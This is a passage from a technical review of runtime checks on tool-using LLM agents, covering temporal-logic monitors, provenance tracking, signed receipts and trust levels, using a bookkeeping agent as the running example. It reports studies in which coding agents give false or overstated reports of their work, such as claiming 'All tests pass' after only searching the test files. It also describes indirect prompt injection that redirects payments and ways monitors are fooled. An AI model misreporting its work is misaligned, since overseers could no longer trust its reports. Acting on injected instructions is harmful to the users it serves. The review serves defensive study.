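Totals and rates also need arithmetic. *SoK*, a review of formal methods for fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a limit on the false alarm rate over a rolling window, which simple past-time logic can't express. A developer can sometimes spell out a small count case by case. For a daily total of 2,000 euros, a logic that can add up values or a language designed for calculations on streams of events is more natural.

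A rule about the past also can't require a later event, such as a confirmation email after every payment. ContrAgent uses a logic that can express this kind of requirement. It treats the rule as active while the email could still follow, and as failed if the session ends without one.

Some systems enforce temporal rules while the model is still generating the call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes one, Agent-C, and reports that agents using it followed the rules in 100% of tests, counting only rules that someone had written down.

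### Replaying recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well temporal rules detect attacks. They ran MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, on recorded runs from public benchmarks rather than on live agents. The benchmarks included AgentDojo, whose attacks hide instructions in data that the agent reads, and STAC, which contains 483 chains of calls that look harmless one by one but end in a harmful action.

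The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one kind of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device.

| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, no attack, GPT-4o | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, final harmful action | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

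Temporal logic contributed little to these results. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and cannot approve any actions after that, so the monitor flagged every action of the five kinds. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, the monitor flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs.

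The AgentDojo detection rates may also be too high, because a run counts as detected if any action in it breaks a rule, even if that action is a payment the user asked for.

Even if the reported rates are taken at face value, false alarms would far outnumber correct ones. If 10 of 1,000 runs contained a successful attack, the monitor would flag about 7 of those and about 290 of the other 990. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking actions.

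A more specific rule flagged a payment only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. With GPT-4o, this reduced false alarms on banking tasks from 11 of 25 harmless runs to 6, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. The researchers also report a highly significant drop in false alarms across many models. However, the specific rule can flag only payments that the general one already flagged, so false alarms could not have risen. Whether the rule is worth using depends more on the loss of about nine percentage points in detection.

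A monitor also relies on the code that turns tool calls into events. At first, the researchers' code treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an approval, to catch "acknowledge". This also matched `invite_user_to_slack`, so inviting someone to Slack counted as approval for everything the agent did afterwards. Correcting this and similar errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. Three other monitors gave the same results as MonPoly on all 347 STAC detections, but they received the same events, so comparing them couldn't have exposed a mistake in the events.

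A replay can't show what an agent would do after the monitor blocked a call. The agent might find another route to the same harm, or abandon the user's task, so the 29.3% doesn't measure how many tasks blocking would spoil. The recordings also lack clock times, so the researchers could test timed rules only on logs they had written themselves.

Approval rules could get a fairer test on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail tasks. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so the test could measure only false alarms.

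Rules about tool calls work poorly when the harm is in the text the agent writes. Many of the unsafe records in R-Judge, another benchmark, involve this kind of harm, such as bad advice or a breach of privacy. The general rules flagged 23.6% of its unsafe records and 16.3% of its safe ones.

### Estimating the chance of success

In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) proposes a monitor that estimates how likely an agent's actions are to lead to different states. A developer defines the possible states and actions. As the agent works, AgentGuard counts how often each action leads from one state to another. From these counts it builds a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the agent chooses an action and chance determines the next state. If 92 of 100 `record_invoice` calls had ended in "recorded", 5 in "timed out" and 3 in "rejected", the probabilities in the model would be 0.92, 0.05 and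 0.03.

A program called a model checker then calculates, for example, the probability that the agent will finish its task and the expected number of steps. AgentGuard can alert a person if a value crosses a threshold. Koohestani gives the example of RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs. A very high expected number of steps could mean that RepairAgent is stuck in a loop.

AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no measurements of how accurate its predictions are or how many failures it catches. Koohestani suggests using P_max, one of its main outputs, to predict whether a repair will succeed. P_max is easy to misread because in a Markov decision process it is the probability of success if the agent makes the best choice at every step, and an agent that chooses badly has a lower probability of success.

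The estimates also depend on how the developer defines the states. If the state "recorded" only means that the tool returned "recorded", silent failures count as successes. A 92% success rate for past calls also doesn't show whether invoice 4471 is in the ledger.

### Valid outputs that carry instructions

In an *indirect prompt injection*, someone writes instructions into a web page, email or document in the hope that an agent will read and follow them. The tool that returns this text can still be working correctly. For example, a mail tool meets its post-condition if it returns an email's sender, subject and body, whatever the body contains. A schema that requires the body to be text will accept injected instructions because they are also text.

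If such an email got the agent to pay invoice 4471 into the wrong bank account, the checks on the payment would still pass. The account number would have a valid format, the money would go to the account named in the call's arguments, and the ledger would show 1,250 euros paid for invoice 4471.

A compromised tool can mislead an agent without giving it instructions. It can return a false account number in the right format, and the agent will use it as if it were correct. A signature on the reply would prove which tool sent it, but not that the number is correct. To check the number, the verifier would have to compare it with a source that the attacker doesn't control.

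Inspecting content alone can't show whether it is dangerous. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to trace what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a web page may be safe to summarise but unsafe if it determines who receives an email. They therefore treat injection as a problem of *information flow*, meaning which sources influenced which actions. An ordinary log may show that the agent read a page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

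### Tracking where a value came from

One of the systems in the survey, Agent-Sentry, records the origin of every argument in a tool call. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, have the agent name the source of each value, such as the user's request or an earlier tool result, and state whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Tools that return text written by outsiders, such as a tool that reads emails, count as untrusted sources. Before any call that changes something, Agent-Sentry runs up to three checks:

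1. A classifier compares the sequence of calls and the origins of the arguments with earlier runs. It allows the call, blocks it or marks it as unclear.
2. If the call is unclear, a program looks up sensitive values, such as account numbers, in a list from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the call if the values are on the list and come from trusted sources.
3. If the call is still unclear, a model compares it with the user's request and the passage that supplied the value.

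Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, and the file contains a new account number. The number is unfamiliar and comes from an untrusted source, but the bookkeeper asked the agent to use that file, so the first two checks are inconclusive. The model in the third check then classifies the number as part of the bill's ordinary content or part of a passage that gives orders.

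Sequeira and colleagues tested two versions of the first check, one with a trained classifier and one with rules. They used their own dataset of 5,380 runs and a smaller set from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a similar benchmark.

| Test | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Own dataset, classifier, new runs | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, rules, same runs used to build them | 94.3% | 95.1% |
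| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, rules, new runs | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, classifier trained only on the own dataset | 90.9% | 64.4% |

The paper's summary gives the figures in the second row, but the third row better indicates how the rules would work on new tasks. Sequeira and colleagues partly attribute the 64.4% to requests in AgentDojo and AgentDyn that leave details such as the account number to a file or email. A bookkeeper whose suppliers email their invoices makes this kind of request, so false alarms could be common in that job.

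It is also unclear how much tracking origins improves detection. On the researchers' own dataset, the model from the third check alone blocked 95.4% of attacks and allowed 98.0% of harmless runs, about as good as the full system. With a less carefully written prompt, those figures fell to 75.5% and 82.0%. The first two checks more clearly reduce how often the model is needed. The full system, with the classifier, used it for only 3.1% of decisions, which saves time and makes the result less dependent on one prompt.

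A convincing fake invoice could still get through, because the third check looks for passages that give orders, and a fake invoice with the attacker's account number might not contain any. Agent-Sentry also has nothing to block if an email misleads the agent into telling the bookkeeper that invoice 4471 has already been paid, because the agent then makes no call that changes anything.

Another weakness is that the agent's own model, which the attacker may already have influenced, identifies each value's origin. Agent-Sentry checks whether a value that the model marks as copied appears in the named source, and it searches earlier untrusted text for the value. These checks reduce but can't eliminate reliance on the model. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, influence is especially hard to follow once an agent has summarised, paraphrased or stored the information. For example, if the agent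 copies an account number from an email into its notes on Monday and pays from the notes on Friday, the number may appear to come from the agent's own records.

A monitor that works out the origins itself can also be fooled. When Kekatos and colleagues tested their rule about known payees by adding text that the monitor wrongly treated as account data, it accepted the attacker's account as known in 94% of the 403 banking attacks it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to accept a payee only if it appeared in the reply to an account lookup that the agent had made. After that, none of the tested manipulations worked, and the rule still flagged the same attacks and harmless runs. A runtime can apply this rule because it can match each reply to its call, but the rule doesn't help if the lookup tool is compromised.

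Kekatos and colleagues also propose that each approval should cover one exact payee and amount, and that a person should confirm every new payee. They couldn't test either idea because the recordings lack the necessary data. Confirmation would help against a fake invoice only if the bookkeeper checked the account number against a source other than the email it came in, such as an older invoice or a phone call to the supplier.

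## Checking the agent's report against a record of the calls

The bookkeeper usually sees only the agent's closing message, not the tools' responses or the ledger. That message can be wrong even if every post-condition passed, so it needs a separate check against the runtime's record of the calls.

The best evidence on how often agents misreport their work comes from coding. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written for developers in real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They also sorted 339 claims that agents had admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after users challenged them. The agent had overstated what its work achieved in 69% of these claims and misreported a number in only 3%. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done",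 but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong repository.

Sometimes the agent never took the step that its claim depends on. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" after only searching the test files. Reports can also leave out most of what the agent did, even when every claim is true. In the 5,851 sessions studied in the paper, which came from the same collection, the median session had 59 tool calls and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one call in eleven.

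### How NabaOS checks a claim

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a runtime that makes a *receipt* for every tool call. A receipt is a record, made outside the model, of the call and what it returned. It contains an identifier, the tool's name, the time, the number of results, a few extracted facts, such as names or amounts, and hashes of the arguments and the output. The runtime signs each receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen.

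The prompt tells the model to tag each factual claim with its source and to cite the receipt that supports it. Basu took the tags from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies ways of knowing. What the code checks depends on the tag:

| Source | Example | What the code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | "5 invoices found" | The count and facts match the receipt |
| Inference | "The supplier seems impatient" | The facts behind the inference are in a receipt |
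| Comparison | "This bill is like last year's" | The comparison is valid, though Basu doesn't explain how the code tests this |
| Cited source | "The tax office gives a rate of 19%" | The agent fetched that source |
| Absence | "Invoice 4471 isn't in the ledger" | The cited search returned no results |
| None | "Suppliers rarely mind a short delay" | Nothing, so NabaOS flags the claim as unverifiable |

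Suppose the bookkeeper asks for the unpaid invoices from supplier S-208. The check would go as follows:

1. The runtime runs the search, which returns five invoices. It creates receipt R17 with a count of 5 and signs it.
2. It passes the search results and the identifier R17 to the model.
3. The model writes "3 invoices found", tags the claim as tool output and cites R17.
4. The code looks up R17, verifies the signature and compares 3 with 5. The claim fails.

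If the model had cited a receipt that didn't exist, the lookup would have shown that the call was invented. After the lookup, NabaOS shows the user the message with one of five trust levels.

The code can compare the two numbers only if it knows what each one counts. If three of the same five invoices are overdue, a program that expected the number 5 would wrongly reject "3 invoices are overdue". The absence check will pass the false claim that invoice 4471 isn't in the ledger if the search reads an out-of-date copy and finds nothing.

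The signature also doesn't cover the number of results, although Basu claims that changing it would invalidate the signature. The runtime signs only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change the number from 5 to 3 and the signature would still be valid. Signing every field would fix this. The model can't alter the number, because it can't edit receipts. An unsigned log would work just as well for catching the model's mistakes if the model couldn't write to it.

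### NabaOS's detection results

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 synthetic responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained a planted error, 200 for each of six error types. NabaOS detected 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses and added 12 milliseconds per response. The best competing method, a trained classifier, detected 68% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct responses.

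| Planted error | Detected by NabaOS |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found", although the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% |
| A cited source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

These figures don't match the headline. The six types are equally common, so the overall detection rate should be their average, 87.2%. Basu also gives rates for the four languages, which are equally common too, but those average 90.8%. The two averages should agree because both cover the same 1,200 responses. None of the six rates in the table is possible for a single run with 200 cases of each type, since 94.2%, for example, would be 188.4 responses. Repeated runs could explain the fractions, but Basu doesn't mention any. The difference between 87% and 91% matters little in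 practice, but the discrepancy makes the other results harder to trust.

The 12-millisecond figure also apparently excludes the time to refetch a cited web page, which Basu puts at 200 to 500 milliseconds.

Two thirds of the test responses contained an error. If only 50 of 1,000 reports contained errors, NabaOS at its headline rates would catch about 45 of those 50 and wrongly flag 38 correct reports.

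It is also unclear how well the results would carry over to real reports. Basu, the paper's only author, designed both the system and the test. Several of the planted errors contradict a specific field of the receipt, such as the number of results, so they are easy for this method to find. Very few of the claims that Yang and colleagues sorted were wrong numbers, and the most common problem, overstated success, has no matching field in the receipt. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

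NabaOS also depends on the model to tag its own claims. Claude models supplied the tags in about 92% of responses, GPT-4 in 88% and open-weight models in 85%. NabaOS treats an untagged response as having no evidence, which is cautious but doesn't help the bookkeeper much. A wrong tag can do more harm. If a supplier sends a polite email and the model infers that the supplier accepts late payment, it may tag that inference as tool output. The code can then check the claim only by comparing it roughly with the facts in the receipt.

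According to Basu, NabaOS can detect invented calls even without tags, because no receipt has the identifier the model cites. But the model cites the identifier in the tag. Without a tag, the code would first have to work out that "I emailed the supplier" is a claim about the mail tool.

### Linking claims to evidence

Other systems link claims to more precise evidence. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes one that ties each claim to an exact passage in a tool's output, using a hash, the passage's position and a quotation. *TRACER* (2026) links each sentence of an answer to a tool result and labels the link as a quotation, compression or inference. *NumTrace* (2026), a method for evaluating financial agents, traces every number in a report to a source passage or to a formula with its inputs. A program could use the formula to recalculate a total that no tool returned.

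In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a program confirms that a call took place by checking the cited events, and confirms that a call did not take place by searching all recorded calls. One matching entry is enough to confirm that an agent emailed a supplier, but confirming that it didn't change the supplier's bank details requires a complete record, because a false denial would pass if the entry for the change were missing.

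Even an exact link between a claim and a tool call doesn't prove the outcome. The agent can link "Invoice 4471 is in the ledger" to the tool's response "Invoice 4471 recorded", although the tool may have written nothing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose linking each claimed outcome to the call that *verified* it and marking claims that have no such call. For the invoice, the verifying call would be a separate one that reads the ledger.

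Checking some claims requires judging whether the record supports them, and models vary in how well they do this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge claims that simple rules couldn't match to a call. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67% as supported, while a human coder accepted 36%.

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built with the newer GPT-6 Astra, did much better. It checks each claim for the kinds of error they had found in earlier reports. It detected 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its warnings were justified. Given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, the same model detected 60%, and 79% of its warnings were justified. The researchers measured both results against their own annotations, which they warn may share errors with the detector. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation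 command had created a file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim, since the command normally creates that file.

### Four checks on the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor to RetryRealistic, their fault-injection testbed. The monitor needs no tags, because it takes the values directly from the agent's final answer. An early version asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. It issued 118 vetoes, 39 of them against correct answers and 46 against wrong ones. This was probably better than chance, since agents without a monitor gave more than twice as many correct answers as fabricated ones, but a veto that is almost as likely to reject a correct answer as a wrong one isn't much use.

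The later version leaves as much as possible to code:

1. **Grounding.** The code extracts the main values from the answer and vetoes it if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. **Restatement.** If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again.
3. **Recomputation.** If the task asks for a sum, average or count, the code recalculates it from the retrieved rows and vetoes a mismatch.
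4. **Drift.** A model checks only whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

Recomputation comes before a grounding veto because a correct total often appears in no tool output. If the five invoices are for 1,250, 900, 430, 310 and 110 euros, recomputation confirms a reported total of 3,000 euros and rejects one of 3,200. But if the tool returned only the first three invoices, the agent would report 2,580 euros, and recomputation would confirm this incomplete total because it uses the same three rows.

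The grounding check is also lenient, because a single matching value is enough. An answer with one real and one invented amount would pass.

After a veto, the monitor tells the agent what to correct, and the agent may revise its answer once. A mistaken veto therefore doesn't necessarily lose a correct answer. These are the results for 2,100 runs with a planned fault in each version:

| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
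|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Without the drift check ("code-only") | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |

The whole improvement shouldn't be credited to these four checks, because the monitor also includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. Once an error has appeared, Sonnet reviews the agent's work after every step and can give it advice up to five times per run. The code-only version seems to have turned off only the drift check and kept this supervision. If so, the experiment didn't measure the effect of the code checks alone. The two Llama agents gained most, with correct answers rising from 19% to 39% and from 33% to 55%, and some of that gain may be due to Sonnet's advice.

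The stronger agents benefited less. The full monitor raised DeepSeek-V4's correct answers from 67.6% to 73.9%, but the code-only version lowered them slightly, to 66.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrications fell by 6.9 points, but its correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. Some vetoes were wrong because the recomputation step misread tasks that required a further calculation, such as converting a total into another currency.

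Supervision also accounts for most of the monitor's model calls. The monitor made 6.4 calls per run on average, while the agent took 11 steps. The final checks need at most one call.

On partial data, the full monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the code-only version didn't reduce it (40.7%). In 224 of 324 such runs, the monitor never acted, because it acts only after an error and truncated data don't produce one. Running the final checks on every answer would remove the need for an error, but the total of 2,580 euros would still pass them.

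### Who writes the record

All these checks assume that the record of calls is accurate and complete. The runtime usually writes that record, and the company that operates the agent controls the runtime. This is enough for an operator who only wants to catch the model's mistakes, but not for a customer who suspects that the operator has altered the record or that the runtime has a bug.

A signature from the operator doesn't solve this. NabaOS uses the same secret key to sign a receipt and to verify it, so anyone who can verify a receipt can also forge one. With a public-key signature, outsiders could verify receipts without being able to forge them, but the operator could still sign a false one. *CATP* (2026) acknowledges that the locally signed receipts it describes can't independently prove the host's honesty.

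Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Hearsay*. They gave the coding agent aider a *hash chain*, in which each log entry includes a hash of the one before it, so later edits can be detected. They then made aider leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because aider had written the false entries itself and nobody had changed them afterwards.

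Records can also be incomplete without tampering. In 19 of 28 runs of another agent, an unmodified SWE-agent, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had requested. SWE-agent had rejected these calls, for example because the model sent several at once, and recorded neither the request nor the rejection. The calls never ran, but the record gave no sign that anything was missing.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) explains why no check on the agent's log alone can establish that the log is complete. Suppose the agent's signed log lists three emails. The agent may have sent only those three, or it may have sent a fourth without logging it. The log is identical in both cases, so a program that reads only the log can't tell which happened. If every email has to pass through a mail gateway run by another team, the gateway's log will show the fourth. But if a person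 uses the same account as the agent, the gateway's log may not show which of them sent it.

Dai and colleagues tested such a second record. From outside the runtime, they logged its traffic with the model and the programs that ran, then compared this log with the runtime's own record. In one set of runs, for which they had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison flagged 64 of 66 altered records and none of 84 unaltered ones. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the runtime.

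The service that receives the call could also write the receipt. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes this in a protocol called Sello. For the invoice, it would work like this:

1. The accounting service receives the call and carries it out or refuses it.
2. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time and hashes of the input and output.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and signs it with its own key.
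4. It publishes the receipt in a public log that shows if anyone alters an entry later.
5. The owner retrieves the receipt, verifies the signature and decrypts the contents.

The agent and its operator don't have the service's key, so they can't forge a receipt for a booking that never reached the service. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took about 0.28, not counting the time to send the receipt to a public log.

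A receipt from the service doesn't replace a post-condition. If the accounting service returns "recorded" without saving the entry, it will sign a receipt for a successful call. The receipt contains only a hash of the output, so the owner also needs a saved copy of the results to check a claim such as "3 invoices found".

Missing receipts are hard to interpret too. An agent that uses a service outside the scheme leaves no receipt, and a log could return only some of the matching receipts. A service could also collude with the operator and sign a false receipt.

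The largest obstacle is adoption. Services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption at zero. In a comparison with seven related systems, Figuera credits none of them with receipts signed by the receiving service. But the paper also says that in one of them, Signet, the receiving server signs its responses with its own key, so the idea may be less unusual than the comparison suggests. Until more services issue receipts, a company can route payments and emails through a gateway that another team runs, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. That protects against a faulty agent or a dishonest agent team, but a supplier in a dispute with the company would still have to trust the company's gateway.

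## Turning check results into trust levels

One message from an agent can come with several verdicts. Suppose the agent writes, "I recorded invoice 4471 for 1,250 euros and emailed the supplier." The tool's response matches its schema, a separate reading of the ledger shows the entry, and no verifier has checked the email. Most bookkeepers don't want to read three verdicts for every sentence, so some systems condense them into a *trust level*, one of a few ordered labels such as "verified", "partly verified" and "unreliable".

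Developers have to choose what the label means. One developer could call this message "verified" because every check passed, and another could call it "partly verified" because no check covered its second half.

### What a level can express

A level can reflect four properties of the evidence:

- **Strength:** how many of the possible errors the check would catch. Reading the ledger catches more than testing the response against a schema.
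- **Coverage:** how much of the output the checks examined. Here they examined the booking but not the email.
- **Independence:** whether the check can go wrong for the same reason as the tool, for example because both read the same faulty cache.
- **Freshness:** how recently the check ran. A colleague may have changed the entry since.

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) ranks checks by the source of their standard of correctness. L0 relies only on the model's own word. L1 uses rules derived from the problem itself, such as a schema, and L2 uses an independent source of truth, such as a measured value or a reading of the ledger. At L3 and L4, a formal system can also show that nothing is missing, for one property at L3 and for a whole domain at L4. L5 would do this for any property, which Yin argues is impossible.

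In one of Yin's tests, a maths problem had two answers, 0 and 2, and the system found only 2. An L2 check, which substituted 2 into the problem, confirmed that answer. Only an L3 check, which compared the system's answer with the full set of solutions, revealed that 0 was missing. A verifier can similarly confirm that three invoices on an agent's list are unpaid but fail to detect that a fourth is missing from the list.

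Yin also requires checks to be independent. A second model's answer counts only as L0, because two models can make the same mistake. A level isn't a probability, so an L2 check may be right more often than an L3 check. The levels are hard to assign consistently. When several models classified checks using Yin's written rules, they agreed with each other fairly well (κ of 0.77–0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but less well with Yin (0.43–0.55).

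Coverage matters most when one label describes a large output. Nimble, a vendor of web search agents, grades each value in a dataset as high, medium or low. The grade for the whole dataset depends on the lower of two shares, the share of cells the agent filled and, according to Nimble's documentation, the share of researched cells graded high or medium. In one example, shares of 96% and 91% give "high confidence". With 200 researched cells, 18 would be graded low, and the overall label wouldn't show which ones.

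Mixing freshness with the other properties can make a label misleading. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes trust levels for *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Each skill has a trust score that can decay over time. A score below 0.25 means "unsigned", and the levels "signed", "community verified" and "formally verified" start at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. A signed skill whose score decays from 0.30 to 0.20 therefore becomes "unsigned", even though it still has its signature. Showing the date of the last check beside the level would avoid this.

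### Labels for claims, skills and agents

The word "verified" can mean different things even within one product. NabaOS, the receipt-based runtime that Basu describes, rates each claim or paragraph for the user as Fully Verified, Mostly Verified, Partial, Unreliable or Ungrounded. The NabaOS documentation lists four other levels for plugins, which add tools to the runtime: Local, Community, Verified and Official. For a plugin, "Verified" means that the NabaOS team has reviewed it. A "Fully Verified" claim only has to agree with the receipts, so it can come from a Local plugin that nobody has reviewed.

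In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) assigns trust levels to skills and uses them to decide when a person must approve an irreversible action. Each skill has a *manifest*, a signed list of what it may do.

| Level | Evidence | Does a person approve irreversible actions on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Yes, every time |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it keeps to its list | No |
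| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents prompted to do damage | No |
| Formal | A program can check a proof that the skill keeps to its list | No |

A signer's assertion therefore removes as many approvals as a test or a proof does. At the two highest levels, the runtime also compares its log with the actual changes during the session and stops if they don't match. Metere describes the formal level as aspirational for now. The paper is inconsistent about actions that aren't on the list. In one passage the runtime refuses them, and in others it may ask a person.

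Metere prefers fixed levels to a continuous score because an agent might argue its score up step by step, whereas people can audit and revoke a level. The operator sets the level before the session starts, and nobody can raise it during the session. Any change to the skill cancels its test result.

A skill passes the test if every change to the test files matches an approved action of the same kind on the same target, and every approved action matches a change. Metere ran this comparison on 5,400 clean simulated runs and 21,600 with a planted fault, and the comparison made no mistakes. However, all the planted faults were of kinds that it catches by definition, which makes the result less impressive. The comparison also ignores content, as Metere acknowledges. If a tested skill recorded invoice 4471 as 12,500 euros, the comparison would confirm that the write was approved and went to the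 right ledger, but it would not check the amount.

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, which gives an entire agent one score for how well it keeps to its declared capabilities. AgentTrust reads the agent's description of itself and generates three kinds of test request. For a weather agent, these might be a question about the weather in Paris, a request to schedule a meeting, and a question about last winter's snowfall in Boston, which sounds relevant but isn't about current weather. A model rates each reply from 0 to 1, and AgentTrust then adjusts the rating using the record of tool calls:

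- If the agent used a declared tool for a request outside its scope, the rating falls by half.
- If it answered a question about current weather from memory, without calling a tool, the rating falls to zero.
- If it used an undeclared tool in any test, the agent's whole score falls to zero.

Red Hat justifies the last rule by arguing that if an agent uses tools it never declared, none of its other scores can be trusted. The rule is sensible for a deliberate violation, but a single false alarm would also give an honest agent a score of zero. A model decides whether each tool matches a declared skill. If it wrongly flagged a tool in 1% of tests, independently each time, an honest agent would have about a 40% chance of scoring zero after 50 tests. Red Hat also warns that this model and the agent may share weaknesses.

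AgentTrust leaves failed tool calls out of the score because they reflect the service and not the agent. The bookkeeper therefore can't tell from a high score whether `record_invoice` works.

An agent's identity and its behaviour also need separate labels. *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, has three identity tiers (verified, asserted by an organisation, and experimental) and a separate trust score. In an earlier version of the draft, an agent in the second tier can have a high score for good behaviour even though nobody has verified its identity cryptographically. That version defines the score as an assessment at a specific moment.

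An agent's label can quickly go out of date because companies replace the model behind it. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, rechecked benchmark tasks that agents had officially passed. They called a pass trusted only if it cleared four checks:

1. Running the benchmark's grader again gives the same result.
2. The answer comes from work that the record shows.
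3. The agent's report makes no serious false claim of success.
4. Five runs of the task give the same result.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 2 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 19 passes were trusted, compared with 14 of 37 for its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol. The samples are small, but a trust label given to one version shouldn't be applied to the next.

### What a pass is worth

How often a result with a "passed" label is right depends on the check and on how often the tool is right to begin with. By Bayes' rule, the share of passed results that are right is

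P(right | pass) = g·s / (g·s + (1 − g)·m),

where g is the share of all results that are right, s is the share of right results that pass, and m is the miss rate.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 results are right, and the check passes 98% of right results and catches 60% of wrong ones. Then 882 right results and 40 wrong ones pass, so 882 of 922 passed results (95.7%) are right. For other checks and tools, the table gives the percentage of passed results that are right, with s, the percentage of right results that pass, held at 98%.

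| Wrong results caught | 50% right before the check | 90% right before the check | 99% right before the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.1% | 90.7% | 99.1% |
| 60% | 71.0% | 95.7% | 99.6% |
| 95% | 95.1% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

If the tool is right 90% of the time, passing the weakest check raises that by only 0.7 percentage points, but the user sees the same tick as for the strongest check. A trust level based only on the strength of the check can also rank results in the wrong order. In the table, a result from the best tool that passes the weakest check is right 99.1% of the time, while a result from the worst tool that passes the strongest check is right only 95.1% of the time.

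The value of a second check depends on how independent it is of the first. If a tool's results are right 90% of the time, and a result passes two checks that each catch 60% of wrong results, the chance that it is right is about 98% when the checks make mistakes independently. If both checks read the same cache and always agree, the chance is about 96%, the same as after one check. A label based only on the number of checks passed would be the same in both cases.

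### Combining levels along a chain

Most tasks take several tool calls. For example, an agent may find an invoice, read the amount, look up the supplier, convert the currency and then record the entry. A simple way to label the whole task is to give it the lowest trust level among its calls.

This rule works for some questions, such as how trustworthy the sources of data are. *Causality Laundering* (2026) ranks sources from least to most trusted: tool descriptions, untrusted tool outputs, trusted tool outputs, user input and system instructions. It gives data with several sources the lowest of their levels. If an account number comes partly from an unknown web page, an attacker may have influenced it, however reliable the other sources are.

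Labelling a chain by its weakest step doesn't work for probabilities. If each of ten steps is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4% of the time. The rule would give 99%, which is correct only if all the errors always occur together. If no two errors ever occur together, the figure is 90%. The weakest step therefore gives only an upper limit on the probability that the whole chain is right.

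The final result can still be right when an earlier step was wrong, because some mistakes don't matter and later steps may correct others. Where possible, the verifier should check the final result directly, for example by comparing the ledger entry with the original invoice. That check can catch an error from any of the ten steps. Multiplying probabilities is more useful for results that nobody can check at the end.

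When a result needs several properties at once, a *gate*, which passes the result only if every check passes, is better than an average. Sediqin and colleagues combine their four checks this way. An agent that reported its work honestly and gave the same answer five times, but invented that answer, would score well on average but fail the gate. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 (42.2%) did. Between a third and a half of the tasks flagged on Agents' Last Exam failed only one check, so dropping any of the four would have passed some of them.

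### Keeping "unknown" and "not checked" apart from "fail"

A result can lack a pass for several reasons, each requiring a different response.

| State | Example | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Not checked | The mail tool has no verifier | Add a check or ask a person |
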